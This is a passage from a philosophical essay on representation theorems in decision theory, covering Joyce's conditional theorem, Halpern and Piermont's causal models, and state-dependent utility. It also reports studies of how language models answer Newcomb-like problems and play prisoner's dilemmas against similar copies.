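Axiom 6 may seem to bring back the problem Joyce found in Fishburn's theorem. Every prospect under the supposition that an asteroid strikes is worse than every prospect under the supposition of a thousand years of peace, so the two suppositions do not overlap.

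But the rankings under the two suppositions don't have to overlap directly. If the agent has some credence in each hypothesis without supposing anything, it can rank news about different ways the asteroid might strike, news about different kinds of peace, and disjunctions that fall in between. This ranking overlaps with the rankings under both suppositions, so it connects them without requiring anything that would make up for the asteroid strike.

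In Joyce's example of how Axiom 6 can fail, everything that could happen if X is true is better than everything that could happen if X is false, and no supposition leaves the agent uncertain about X. A rational agent could be in this position, so Axiom 6 is a structural condition. But it requires much less than Fishburn's axiom does.

### Belief as a starting point

Like Joyce's extension of Bolker's theorem, his conditional theorem takes judgements of likelihood as given, so it does not recover everything from choice.

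Joyce argues that preferences could not supply all of a rational agent's beliefs anyway, because the strength of a person's desires does not limit what they can believe. The employee waiting to hear about their pay ranked the news in a way that was compatible with any credence in a raise between 0 and 2/3. If rational agents believed only what their preferences forced them to believe, the employee could have no view on whether a raise was less likely than a coin landing heads. They could have that view if their ranking also included much better and much worse propositions, because their credence in a raise would then have to be close to 1/3. He adds that a Buddhist who had extinguished all desire could still consider some events unlikely.

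If an agent can have beliefs that its preferences do not determine, conditions on preference cannot ensure that those beliefs are rational. Joyce proves that an agent with bounded desires could satisfy Bolker's axioms, and have no belief that conflicts with its preferences, yet violate the laws of probability. For example, it might consider X more likely than Y and also consider not-X more likely than not-Y. He concludes that the laws of probability must apply to beliefs directly.

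This is a good reason not to treat rational belief as a by-product of rational desire, but it doesn't help an observer who has only the agent's choices. In particular, the observer would not know what kind of supposition the agent uses. In Newcomb's problem, an agent that supposes causally thinks the opaque box is equally likely to be full whichever act it supposes, while an agent that treats its acts as evidence thinks the box is more likely to be full on the supposition that it takes only that box. The theorem takes these judgements as given, as part of the likelihood ranking.

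Joyce had complained that it was hard to see where causation came into Armendt's conditions. Joyce's own seven axioms do not mention causation. Causation enters only through a condition that a causal theorist adds to the likelihood ranking, and Joyce lets the theorist choose a condition that fits their preferred analysis of causal judgement.

Many other decision theories fit this form. *Confession of a causal decision theorist*, which defines supposition functions slightly more broadly than Joyce does, observes that one can replace the usual "if this were so, that would be so" in causal decision theory with any other conditional that meets a few weak constraints. Joyce thinks any reasonable decision theory should be expressible in his form. If he is right, we learn little about which theory an agent follows from the fact that it satisfies the seven axioms.

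### Comparisons that nobody can offer

The preference ranking also includes far more than an agent could reveal by choosing. An agent that takes both boxes reveals at most that it finds taking both, supposing it takes both, at least as good as taking one, supposing it takes one. The theorem also requires the agent to compare "the opaque box is full, supposing I take one box" with "the opaque box is empty, supposing I take both". Nobody can offer the agent that choice, because it cannot choose what the box contains.

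The same is true of the test configuration. The traveller can choose between the sea and the mountains, but not between sunshine at one and snow at the other, so an observer would have to ask whether the traveller considers those two outcomes equally good.

This problem is more serious if preferences are dispositions to choose, because it is then unclear what most of Joyce's ranking describes. If they are judgements, the traveller can compare the two prospects without being able to bring either about. Unlike Savage, Joyce avoids prospects that a reasonable agent might regard as impossible, which makes his comparisons easier to understand but no easier to observe.

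### Filling the gaps

The axioms require an agent to compare every pair of prospects under every pair of suppositions. Joyce assumes this only to simplify the proof, and says that the full theory should use incomplete rankings. Here too, he requires only that a rational agent's rankings can be extended to satisfy completeness and atomlessness.

This defends a structural condition only if a reasonable agent could accept the additions, as the dispute over Fishburn's axiom showed. Joyce (1999), in *Evidential Decision Theory*, claims that all the structural axioms in Bolker's theorem pass this test.

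The reply preserves the axioms as standards of rationality, but it makes the theorem less useful for measuring an agent's attitudes, because there may be several ways to fill the gaps. Suppose the employee thinks a raise is more likely than two heads in a row but less likely than heads on one toss, and has no more precise view. They could extend their ranking to give a raise any credence between 0.25 and 0.5. By the theorem, each extension would determine a single credence, but the employee's actual attitudes give no basis for choosing between extensions. Joyce notes that Jeffrey did not insist on unique credences.

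Bradley accepts this consequence. He describes large parts of *Decision Theory with a Human Face* as a dialogue with Joyce's book, and he builds on the theorems of Bolker and Joyce. But he denies that rationality requires people to have opinions about everything. For those who don't, he develops a theory of imprecise belief based on preferences that they could coherently extend.

Bradley's theorems for preferences over conditionals, such as the one in *A Unified Bayesian Decision Theory* (2006), don't take belief as a primitive. Joyce objected to Bradley's 1999 theorem because it assumed that for any propositions X and Y, there is some Z that makes "Y and Z" as good as X. If X is a thousand years of peace and Y is the asteroid, Z would have to make up for the asteroid. Joyce found the same problem in Fishburn's theorem.

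Meacham and Weisberg object that someone can be representable as maximising expected utility without doing so. This objection applies only in part to Joyce's theorem. Joyce assigns utilities by finding numbers that fit the agent's rankings, but he does not define beliefs in terms of preferences.

Joyce's theorem needs an agent's causal beliefs as an input, which is its main limitation for an observer who wants to learn those beliefs. In *A Representation Theorem for Causal Decision Making*, Halpern and Piermont instead derive them from the agent's preferences over interventions.

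## Can choices reveal an agent's causal beliefs and how it uses them?

Halpern and Piermont infer an agent's causal beliefs from which further interventions it considers pointless. For example, someone who believes that a switch turns on a light sees no point in pressing the switch and also turning on the light some other way.

### Structural causal models

Halpern and Piermont represent causal beliefs with structural causal models, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl has championed. Factors outside the model determine its exogenous variables, while each endogenous variable has an equation that gives its value in terms of other variables. No variable may depend on itself through a chain of others, so the equations and the values of all the exogenous variables (a "context") determine the value of every endogenous variable.

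Their example is a simplified Federal Reserve, in which every variable is either low (0) or high (1). Growth and the previous interest rate are exogenous, and the equations are:

rate = previous rate

inflation = 1 − rate

employment = 1 − rate × (1 − growth)

A high rate therefore keeps inflation low, but also lowers employment unless growth is high. The intervention do[rate ← 1] replaces the first equation with "rate = 1" and leaves the other two alone, so inflation and employment respond to the new rate. If the Fed's utility is 2 × employment − inflation, the results are:

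| | High growth | Low growth |
|---|---|---|
| Set the rate high | 2 | 0 |
| Set the rate low | 1 | 1 |

If the Fed has credence g in high growth, setting the rate high has expected utility 2g and setting it low has expected utility 1, so the Fed prefers a high rate when g is above 0.5. It would do better with a conditional intervention, "if growth is high, set the rate high, otherwise set it low", which has expected utility 2g + (1 − g) = 1 + g. Halpern and Piermont's theorem starts from the agent's ranking of all such conditional interventions. The condition can concern any variable, but the agent can intervene only on endogenous ones.

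### Two people who disagree about smoking

The smoking problem shows how preferences can reveal a causal belief. Suppose, for simplicity, that two people agree that everyone with a certain gene smokes and gets cancer, and that nobody else smokes or gets cancer. One thinks that the gene makes people smoke and that smoking causes cancer. The other agrees with Fisher that the gene causes smoking and cancer separately.

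Smoking causes cancer: smoking = gene, cancer = smoking

Gene causes both: smoking = gene, cancer = gene

These models make the same predictions when nobody intervenes, so the two people can have the same credences about who smokes and who gets cancer. We can tell the two people apart by asking them about interventions on someone who doesn't have the gene, doesn't smoke and doesn't have cancer. As before, smoking is worth 2 and cancer −1,000.

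| Intervention | If smoking causes cancer | If the gene causes both |
|---|---|---|
| Make the person smoke | −998 | 2 |
| Make the person smoke and give them cancer | −998 | −998 |
| Make the person smoke and prevent cancer | 2 | 2 |

Someone who thinks smoking causes cancer is indifferent between the first two interventions, and would value a drug that prevented cancer in a person made to smoke. Someone who thinks the gene, not smoking, causes cancer is indifferent between the first and third, and would see no value in the drug for that person.

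The observer can also check that the person who blames smoking for cancer doesn't think cancer causes smoking. On that person's model, giving someone cancer is worth −1,000, whether or not one also keeps them from smoking. Giving them cancer and making them smoke is worth −998. So the person expects cancer to leave smoking unchanged.

Halpern and Piermont define an agent's causal beliefs in terms of its preferences. In a given situation, the agent believes that setting Y to y results in Z = z if it is indifferent between setting Y to y alone and setting both Y to y and Z to z.

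### The five axioms

The agent's ranking of conditional interventions must be complete and transitive. It must also satisfy five axioms.

A1, Cancellation, applies to two equally long lists of conditional interventions that, in every situation, prescribe the same interventions the same number of times. If every item on the first list except the last is at least as good as its counterpart on the second, then the last item on the second list must be at least as good as the last item on the first. Otherwise the first list would be better overall, even though the two lists prescribe the same things.

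Savage's P2 is a special case. Suppose the Fed finds always setting a high rate at least as good as setting one only when growth is low. P2 then requires it to find setting a high rate only when growth is high at least as good as never setting one. In each comparison, the two options differ only in what the Fed does when growth is high.

A2, Model Uniqueness, requires the agent to consider at most one combination of endogenous values possible in each context before anyone intervenes. All its uncertainty is then about the exogenous variables. This seems to exclude someone who is unsure what causes what, but Halpern and Piermont suggest adding an exogenous variable that acts as a switch. If the Fed doubts that interest rates affect inflation, the equation can become:

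inflation = 1 − rate × switch

When the switch is 1, a high rate lowers inflation, and when the switch is 0, the rate has no effect. They concede that this may not suit applications where the set of variables is fixed in advance.

A3, Definiteness, requires every intervention to have some result for every other variable, in the sense just defined. A4, Centeredness, requires that setting variables to the values they already have changes nothing else. A5, Recursivity, rules out cycles, so if smoking affects cancer, cancer can't affect smoking.

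Cancellation is a plausible requirement of rationality, but Recursivity, which rules out causal cycles, is not, because someone can reasonably think that wages and prices affect each other. Treating this year's wages and next year's as separate variables would often remove the cycle, but then the observer has to choose the right variables before testing the axioms.

The theorem also makes the strong structural assumption that the agent ranks every intervention on every endogenous variable, including giving someone cancer without changing anything else. An intervention that sets all the endogenous variables at once resembles Savage's constant acts, since it yields the same values in every context. However, the theorem doesn't require endlessly divisible events, because each variable has only finitely many values.

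### Building the model

Halpern and Piermont need only the cancellation axiom to derive a set of states and utilities that are summed across those states, by an earlier theorem of Blume, Easley and Halpern. These states have no causal structure.

Halpern and Piermont use the agent's indifferences to rank complete descriptions of the world by how close they are to a given starting point. If a person thinks smoking causes cancer, and the starting point is no gene, no smoking and no cancer, then the closest description in which the person smokes is no gene, smoking and cancer. Halpern and Piermont prove that making the person smoke is exactly as good as setting every endogenous variable to its value in that closest description. This lets them apply a theorem of Bjorndahl and Halpern that gives probabilities and utilities for models based on closest worlds, like those of Stalnaker and Lewis.

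Finally, they convert the closest worlds into equations. They put the endogenous variables in an order such that none affects an earlier one, then define each equation in turn. In the example, the context determines the equation for smoking. Setting smoking to each value in each context determines the equation for cancer. Since each context the agent considers possible comes with a single description of the world, the probability of that description becomes the probability of the context. The agent then ranks interventions by:

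U(A) = Σ P(context) · u(what A results in, given the context)

An agent's ranking has a representation of this form if and only if it satisfies A1 to A5.

### What is unique and what is not

Several causal models may fit the same ranking. Suppose we add tooth colour to the smoking example, and the agent doesn't care about it. The agent is then indifferent between making someone smoke, making them smoke and staining their teeth, and making them smoke and keeping their teeth white. So the agent's preferences fit both a model in which smoking stains teeth and one in which it doesn't.

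Halpern and Piermont rule this out by strengthening A3 to Strong Definiteness, which requires that after an intervention, exactly one value of each remaining variable makes no difference. Any two models that represent the ranking then give the same effects for every intervention, in every context the agent considers possible.

This axiom is demanding. It applies even when an intervention fixes all the other variables, so the agent must care about each variable for its own sake. Someone who thinks that smoking causes cancer by leaving tar in the lungs, and who cares about tar only because it causes cancer, violates the axiom.

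The tar example suggests that Strong Definiteness isn't necessary for a unique model, although Halpern and Piermont describe it as both necessary and sufficient. The person's preferences show that they think removing the tar would prevent the cancer. They also rank making someone smoke equal to making them smoke and adding tar, but below making them smoke and removing it. These preferences determine the whole chain from smoking to tar to cancer, because A5 rules out an effect of cancer on tar. The important condition is that the agent cares about each variable or something it affects.

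The theorem doesn't guarantee unique credences, even when the causal model is unique. The utilities can depend on the exogenous variables, so we can change the credence in a context and rescale the utilities there to compensate. For example, if the Fed has credence 0.6 in high growth, setting the rate high is worth 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 and setting it low is worth 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 1 = 1. Suppose we reduce the credence to 0.3, double the utilities under high growth and multiply those under low growth by 4/7. The values are still 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 and 0.3 × 2 + 0.7 × 4/7 = 1, and every conditional intervention also keeps its value. An observer can exclude the second description by assuming, as the example does, that the Fed cares only about inflation and employment. Without such an assumption, the observer can learn from the Fed's preferences what it thinks interest rates do, but not how likely it thinks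 high growth is.

### Other routes to a causal graph

Gonzalez-Soto, Sucar and Escalante (2019), in *Von Neumann-Morgenstern and Savage Theorems for Causal Decision Making*, start from Savage's framework. Their agent doesn't know the true causal model and has credences over a family of causal graphs, in which arrows run from causes to effects. If the agent satisfies a version of Savage's axioms, it ranks acts by:

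U(a) = Σ u(c) · [Σ P(g) · P(c | do(a), g)]

The outer sum runs over outcomes and the inner one over graphs, which handles uncertainty about causes without a switch variable. But the causal interpretation comes from an additional axiom, that choosing an act is intervening on a variable of the true model. The ranking also depends only on the average over graphs. An agent that is certain smoking causes cancer half the time may therefore rank acts exactly like one that gives equal credence to smoking always causing cancer and never causing it.

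Schenone's *Causality* (2018) also builds on Savage, but its axioms on preferences hold exactly when a unique causal graph represents those preferences. The graph shows which variables the agent considers independent of one another, given the values of others. Halpern and Piermont recover equations, which give more detail than a graph about how each cause works.

In *Subjective Causality in Choice* (2021), by Ellis and Thysen, the agent sees a dataset and chooses an action, and the observer infers a causal graph from how the agent's choices vary with the data. The agent therefore never has to rank interventions on variables it can't control. Halpern and Piermont also mention Alexander and Gilboa's 2023 proposal, which treats causality as a way of shortening descriptions. On this approach, a causal claim is justified if it allows a shorter program to generate what someone has observed.

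### Two readings of a one-boxer

In Halpern and Piermont's theorem, an agent evaluates an act as an intervention. An observer who makes this assumption may attribute the wrong causal beliefs to an agent that treats its acts as evidence, for example in Newcomb's problem.

A one-boxer may be an evidential reasoner, or a causal reasoner with some credence q that its choice determines what is in the box, so that the box is full if and only if it takes one box. Let r be its credence that the box is full if its choice has no influence. With prizes of $1,000,000 and $1,000, and utility linear in money:

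U(one box) = 1,000,000q + 1,000,000(1 − q)r

U(both boxes) = 1,000 + 1,000,000(1 − q)r

The terms with r cancel, so the causal reasoner takes one box whenever q is above 0.001. It does so even when it is 99.8% sure that the contents are already settled.

The evidential reasoner has the same threshold. It takes one box whenever its credence that the box is full is more than 0.001 higher conditional on taking one box than conditional on taking both. Changing the prizes doesn't distinguish the two reasoners, because both thresholds change in the same way. If the opaque box can hold only $1,001, each becomes 1,000/1,001, or about 0.999. An observer who varied the prizes could therefore measure how strongly the agent connects its choice with the contents, but couldn't tell whether it considers the connection causal.

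The test from the smoking example doesn't distinguish the evidential reasoner from the causal reasoner either. If the evidential reasoner thinks the predictor is infallible and the causal reasoner is certain that its choice fills the box, neither will pay for a guarantee that the box is full when it takes one box. An observer using Halpern and Piermont's definition would conclude that both think taking one box results in a full box.

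Other evidence could distinguish the evidential reasoner from the causal reasoner. Suppose an outsider tosses a coin after the prediction and makes the agent take one box on heads and both on tails. The predictor forecast what the agent would do if left alone and couldn't foresee the toss. The evidential reasoner hopes for tails, because the result is no evidence about the prediction, while a causal reasoner that thinks the act itself affects the contents hopes for heads.

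The table also includes functional decision theory, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares proposed. An agent following this theory treats its decision as the output of a mathematical function and chooses the output that would have the best results, including results produced through other systems that compute the same function. These systems include a predictor that simulates the agent, but not a gene.

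| Agent | Takes one box? | Hopes to be made to take one box? | Smokes if the gene causes both? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential reasoner | yes | no | no |
| Causal reasoner who thinks the act affects the box | yes | yes | yes |
| Functional reasoner | yes | no | yes |

These tests have limits. An evidential reasoner may smoke if it accepts Eells's argument that knowing its own desires already gives it any evidence its choice could provide. A causal reasoner may think that its decision affects the box but a forced act would not. The coin test relies on what the agent says it hopes for, because if the agent could choose which act the outsider made it perform, that choice might be evidence about the prediction.

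Such evidence is hard to collect from people. José Luis Bermúdez examined the proposed real-life cases and concluded that none was an actual Newcomb problem, according to *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026), which argues that the problem could arise in real life. Language models are easier to test because a developer can run several copies of the same model on the same input, so each copy's answer is evidence about the others'.

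### Newcomb-like questions for language models

In December 2024, Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues published a dataset, now known as DTBench, of questions about Newcomb-like problems. According to Epoch AI, it has 537 multiple-choice questions, most of them new. Of these, 407 test whether a model can reason correctly about such problems, and random guessing would score 40% on them. The other 130 concern attitudes, such as whether to take one box, and have no objectively correct answer.

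The original study found that models that did better on the capability questions, and on general tests, were more likely to favour taking one box. Anthropic found the same relation between capability and evidential attitudes when it tested Claude Opus 4.7 in 2026. The best models now have little trouble with the capability questions. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 answered 98% of them correctly.

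Giving the evidential answer on this dataset doesn't show that an agent reasons evidentially, because functional decision theory usually gives the same answer. Emery Cooper, who checked the questions, reviewed those on which Opus 4.7 did not fully agree with evidential decision theory, excluding some she considered confounded. She thought the two theories gave the same answer in 13 of the remaining 17. One of those 13 resembled the smoking problem, and Opus 4.7 chose the equivalent of not smoking, although Cooper thinks both theories recommend smoking there.

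A discussion of *Opus 4.7 Part 1* gives an example of a confounded question. Opus 4.7 was asked whether an AI assistant must warn the programmer when it notices that a training program will make an agent behave more as causal decision theory recommends. It answered "No" all four times, which counts as a causal answer. But someone who rejects causal decision theory could easily think that no warning was necessary.

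*Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder* (2026) describes an informal test of seven models from early 2026, including Claude Opus 4.5, ChatGPT 5.2 and Gemini 3. ("Thirder" refers to a separate probability puzzle.) All seven took one box. Six answered the smoking problem, and all six chose to smoke, though Kimi K2.5 expressed little confidence in its answer. These choices match the functional row in the table, but they also match a causal reasoner who believes in influence and an evidential reasoner who accepts Eells's argument. The models may also have been repeating answers common in online discussions of these problems.

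When the same test was run with $1,001 in place of the million dollars, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5 switched to taking both boxes, four models still took only one, and Qwen3-Max declined to answer. DeepSeek assumed a predictor that was right 99% of the time and calculated expected payoffs of about $991 for one box and $1,010 for both. Grok 4 got similar figures but still took one box. These figures are news values, so Grok's choice went against evidential as well as causal decision theory. The test used only a few prompts and asked for the models' "personal" answers, which may have affected the results.

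### Cooperation with similar models

The prisoner's dilemma gives models a choice of moves rather than a question about theory. Two players each cooperate or defect without knowing what the other will do. For example, the payoffs to one player might be:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 1 | −1 |
| Defect | 2 | 0 |

Defecting yields 1 more than cooperating whatever the other player does, so a causal reasoner who believes the moves are causally independent defects. But if the other player is a copy that will make the same move, cooperating is evidence of a payoff of 1 and defecting of a payoff of 0, so an evidential reasoner cooperates.

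Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, gave nine models a score for their similarity to the other player, from 0% to 100% in steps of ten, and sampled each decision ten times. When similarity wasn't mentioned, every model except the older GPT-4o defected almost every time. Six models, including Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6, always defected at a score of 0% and always cooperated at 100%, reaching full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at a score of 80%, but never at higher scores.

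We can't infer a model's decision rule from the point at which it switches unless we also know how it interprets the score. With the payoffs above, an evidential reasoner that takes the score as the probability that both players make the same move cooperates above 75%. If it instead assumes that the other player copies its move with that probability and otherwise defects, it cooperates above 50%. Kundu and colleagues found both interpretations in the models' written reasoning, the second more often. A causal reasoner that took the score as the probability of controlling the other player's move would switch at the same points.

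The models also responded to details that should carry little information. Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20 and Qwen 3.5 27B cooperated even when the prompt said only that a score existed but was unavailable. Gemini and Claude responded to scores that were random noise. Some models cooperated much less when the prompt described differences between the players rather than similarities.

### Stated views and choices

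In Kundu and colleagues' experiment, the models' written reasoning mostly fit their moves. GPT-5.4 mini tended to treat the other player as a separate decision-maker it couldn't control, and it defected. As the similarity score rose, the models' reasoning more often used the idea that similar players will choose alike. The models rarely mentioned the players' combined welfare, which counts against the explanation that they cooperated out of kindness.

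The decision theory a model says it prefers doesn't always predict its choices. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol each said they preferred functional decision theory 100 times out of 100. Before its RL training, Kimi K2.6 also mostly favoured theories of this kind when it rejected causal decision theory. Asked 20 times whether cooperating with an identical copy is irrational, it never answered yes. It also always cooperated at 100% similarity in Kundu and colleagues' experiment. But the researchers who trained Kimi selected 32 descriptions of the dilemma on which its initial rate of cooperation varied, even though all 32 described a game against a copy.

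One of Kimi's answers from the start of training helps to distinguish the two readings of a one-boxer. Kimi was setting prices against an identical copy, and considered whether the two outputs were causally linked. It concluded that the copies would produce their answers independently from the same input, but that it was "effectively choosing for both", and it cooperated. This favours an evidential or functional reading over a belief in causal influence. But the evidence is Kimi's written reasoning rather than its move, and earlier in the same answer Kimi had argued for defection.

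## Are the recovered numbers the agent's real beliefs and desires?

On the interpretive view, an agent's credences and utilities are the ones that a theorem recovers from its choices. Halpern and Piermont similarly define causal beliefs in terms of preferences. Meacham and Weisberg explain in *Rejecting Representationalism* that the interpretive view would give numerical credences an exact meaning and tie them to something more observable than everyday talk of confidence.

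The view needs a theorem that yields a single set of credences, and Bolker's theorem generally doesn't. Savage's seems to, but the credences are unique only under an assumption that we cannot confirm from the agent's choices.

### State-dependent utility

Savage assumes that an outcome has the same utility in every state. In 1990, Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane showed how much depends on this assumption. Suppose a bettor considers an act that pays one prize if the government wins an election and a smaller one if it loses.

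| | Government wins | Government loses | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| First description | credence 1/2, utility 8 | credence 1/2, utility 2 | 4 + 1 = 5 |
| Second description | credence 2/3, utility 6 | credence 1/3, utility 3 | 4 + 1 = 5 |

The second description multiplies every utility by 3/4 if the government wins and by 3/2 if it loses. Since 2/3 × 3/4 and 1/3 × 3/2 both equal 1/2, every act keeps its expected utility and no choice changes. *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility* (Baccelli 2019) gives the general rule. We can replace the credences p with any credences q that are positive in every state, as long as we multiply the utilities in each state s by p(s)/q(s). The bettor's choices are therefore compatible with any credence in a government win strictly between 0 and 1.

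Savage's postulates can't rule out the second description, because it represents the same preferences. Even P3 holds, since multiplying utilities by a positive number keeps outcomes in the same order.

More than one description may have constant utilities, which is a problem for the reply that we should choose such a description because it is simpler. Suppose a florin will be worth two dollars if the government wins and one dollar if it loses. A bettor values money in proportion to its amount and is indifferent between winning a dollar on either result. An observer who assumes that a dollar has the same utility in both states will infer a credence of 1/2 that the government wins. But the bettor is also indifferent between winning one florin if the government wins and two florins if it loses, since each prize would be worth two dollars. An observer who assumes that a florin has the same utility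 in both states will therefore infer a credence of 2/3. Each description holds the utility of one currency constant, and neither is simpler than the other.

Savage could answer that the real outcomes are the experiences the money buys. This helps only if the observer already knows that those experiences are worth the same whoever wins. Ramsey's coin test has the same weakness, as Baccelli points out. Someone with credence 2/3 in heads would pass the test for a credence of 1/2 if they valued every prize half as much after heads as after tails.

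### When the agent can influence the states

The economist Jacques Drèze found that choices can reveal more if the agent can influence which state occurs. Suppose the bettor can campaign against the government, reducing its chance of winning from 1/2 to 1/4. If we keep the multipliers 3/4 and 3/2, the credences after campaigning, multiplied by these, must give 1/4 for a win and 3/4 for a defeat. The credences must then be 1/3 and 1/2, which don't sum to 1, so the second description fails.

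Baccelli generalises this result. With n states, the credences are unique if the agent's acts give the states n linearly independent sets of probabilities. The proof assumes that influencing the states doesn't itself reduce utility more under some acts than others, and that the multipliers don't vary from act to act. If they could vary, we could rescale each act separately, and the credences would no longer be unique.

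Causal decision theorists can make little use of this remedy, because the states in their theory are outside the agent's control. The bettor's choices might reveal how likely it thinks a government defeat would be if it campaigned, but they wouldn't reveal how it divides its credence among the hypotheses about what makes campaigns work.

Armendt's theorem does fix the credences, because his agent also compares prospects that are conditional on different hypotheses. If the bettor values a dollar given a government win exactly as much as a dollar given a defeat, dollars have the same utility in both states. But nobody can offer the bettor a choice between those prospects, and Joyce's comparisons across suppositions have the same drawback.

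Beliefs can be easier to recover from some agents that don't maximise expected utility. For example, a cautious agent might have several probability functions and judge each act by its lowest expected utility. It then evaluates different acts with different probabilities, which limits rescaling in the same way as campaigning does. However, Baccelli warns that the probabilities inferred from such an agent's choices may reflect its dislike of uncertainty as well as its beliefs.

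### The same choices under a different rule

In 2000, Lyle Zynda argued that we can also change the agent's decision rule. Suppose the walker deciding whether to take an umbrella has degrees of confidence from 1 for the impossible to 10 for the certain, so that a credence of p becomes 9p + 1. Confidence in rain is then 6.4 and confidence in no rain is 4.6. These sum to 11, but the walker's confidence that it will either rain or not is 10, so these degrees of confidence don't obey the laws of probability.

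Now suppose the walker subtracts 1 from each degree of confidence before multiplying it by a utility. Taking the umbrella scores 5.4 × 5 + 3.6 × 5 = 45, and leaving it scores 5.4 × 0 + 3.6 × 10 = 36. Every score is nine times the expected utility, so this rule always ranks the options as expected utility does. We can't tell from the walker's choices whether the walker has probabilistic credences and maximises expected utility, or has these degrees of confidence and follows the other rule.

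One might reply that the two scales are like Celsius and Fahrenheit. Meacham and Weisberg give a stranger example:

f(p) = 1/(1 − p) − 2, with f(1) infinite

This assigns −1 to the impossible, 0 to an even chance and 8 to a credence of 0.9. It keeps propositions in the same order but has no upper limit and doesn't add up as probabilities do. They use it against David Christensen, who wanted to argue for probabilistic credences without assuming that agents have the credences a theorem assigns them. He relied instead on the norm that people ought to prefer to stake a prize on whichever proposition they are more confident in. An agent whose degrees of belief are f(p) satisfies this norm just as well as one whose degrees of belief are p.

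Zynda responded that the only real features of belief are those that all such descriptions share, such as the walker finding rain more likely than no rain. Meacham and Weisberg object that we also need to know how much more likely a person finds one thing than another. Someone would hardly need to think before staking a prize on 2 + 2 = 4 rather than on George W. Bush being an alien. Deciding whether to stake it on Bush or Dick Cheney being an alien would take longer, presumably because the credences are closer.

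Comparisons seem to be more informative than this objection implies. If the walker finds rain as likely as drawing one of six particular tickets from a hat of ten, we can learn from that comparison how likely the walker finds rain, and the comparison holds whether we write the credences as p or as f(p). For an agent with enough such comparisons, p and f(p) could be two notations for the same state of mind.

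In *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory*, Elliott asks whether the alternatives describe different psychologies or are notational variants, and points out that without an answer it is unclear what we can learn even from the usual probabilities. The difference might lie in how the agent combines belief and desire when it decides, which its choices alone would not reveal. Zynda allowed that simplicity, or fit with the rest of what we know, might favour the probabilistic description, but the theorem doesn't provide those arguments.

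### Agents that violate the axioms

So far we have assumed that the agent satisfies the axioms, but people often don't. Some drive three miles to save ten cents a gallon on petrol, although the petrol used on the drive costs more than they save. Many would cross town to save $10 on a $50 grocery bill, but not on a $2,295 computer. In experiments, Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found preference reversals that suggest people regularly violate transitivity.

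We could say that these people enjoy a bargain so much that they do maximise expected utility. Meacham and Weisberg reply that if utility includes every impulse and habit that affects choice, it is only what remains of a preference once we factor out belief. We could then no longer describe someone who gives in to temptation as acting against their own interests.

A more modest claim is that people approximately satisfy the axioms, and that their credences are close to the ones a theorem assigns to similar preferences that satisfy the axioms exactly. Meacham and Weisberg reply that other theories at the same level of abstraction predict human choices better. One is cumulative prospect theory, which grew out of a theory that Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed to explain violations of expected utility.

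Restricting the interpretive view to agents that satisfy the axioms still leaves a problem, because such an agent could have credences and utilities other than those the theorem assigns. Suppose Sherlock Holmes maximises expected utility, and then acquires Moriarty's credences and utilities while keeping his own preferences. Because his preferences are unchanged, the theorem still assigns him his original credences and utilities, which he no longer has.

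Finally, we could define credences and utilities as whatever the theorem assigns. Then people who violate the axioms have neither, and people who satisfy them maximise expected utility by definition, so advising anyone to maximise expected utility would be useless.

An agent can be representable as having certain credences and utilities without actually having them, and this also affects the argument that expected utility is a norm. In one of Meacham and Weisberg's examples, Jones wants nothing more than to drink the whisky in front of him. If rationality required only that his behaviour fit some set of credences and utilities, he could rationally pour the whisky down the sink, provided he behaved like a puritan who maximised expected utility. They conclude that we should defend decision theory's norms as we defend moral principles, by testing them against our considered judgements about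 particular cases.

These arguments are convincing against anyone who thinks a theorem alone can tell us what credences are. They are weaker against David Lewis, who thought that decision theory, without its frills, was the core of our common-sense understanding of people. He took belief to be the state that typically plays a certain role between evidence and action. As Elliott explains, the theory then only has to fit typical people well enough, and an individual can depart from it a great deal. Elliott also thinks we can relax many of its idealisations, and he has published a representation theorem for "frequently irrational agents", whose credences need not obey the laws of probability. But a theory that only has to fit well enough still has rivals that fit better.

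### Evidence beyond choice

Lewis would also consider the agent's evidence and how the agent would have behaved given different evidence, but he thought many interpretations would still fit. Elliott illustrates why with three possible worlds that the agent's evidence and options never distinguish.

| | World 1 | World 2 | World 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First description | credence 0.1, utility 3 | credence 0.2, utility 6 | credence 0.3, utility 9 |
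| Second description | credence 0.3, utility 7 | credence 0.3, utility 7 | credence 0, utility 5 |

Both descriptions give the three worlds a total credence of 0.6 and a credence-weighted average utility of 7. If nothing the agent observes or does ever separates these worlds, the two descriptions predict the same behaviour throughout its life. This example uses Jeffrey's theory, but Elliott reports that Robert Williams obtained the same kind of result for Lewis's causal decision theory.

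Lewis's solution was to choose the more reasonable interpretation, which attributes attitudes that make sense for someone who has lived that agent's life. We do something like this when we assume that a stranger carrying an umbrella expects rain and doesn't just like carrying one. But Lewis said little about what makes an interpretation reasonable, so we don't know how many interpretations his principle would exclude.

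Elliott thinks it is a mistake to assume, as theorists who apply Savage's theorem to choices usually do, that we can find out how someone ranks two options by considering what they would do if those were the only two. A person deciding between Thai and Italian food could also dance like a chicken or sing a Springsteen ballad. To find out how they rank the last two, we would have to imagine a situation in which they could do nothing else. Anyone who discovered that they were in such a situation would revise many of their beliefs about the world, so their choice would tell us little about their present credences.

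Wallis's device for the man choosing between a swim, a shower and a beer avoids this problem, because the man ranks his options before anyone restricts them. But an experimenter can use it only with options they can provide, and Savage's theorem requires far more options than that.

Joyce can answer the Holmes example better because he refuses to reduce belief to preference. If Holmes acquired Moriarty's beliefs, his new ranking of what is likely would probably conflict with his old preferences. He would then violate Coherence, and the theorem would no longer assign him any attitudes. But an observer would need to know Holmes's beliefs to notice the conflict.

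### Starting from credences and utilities

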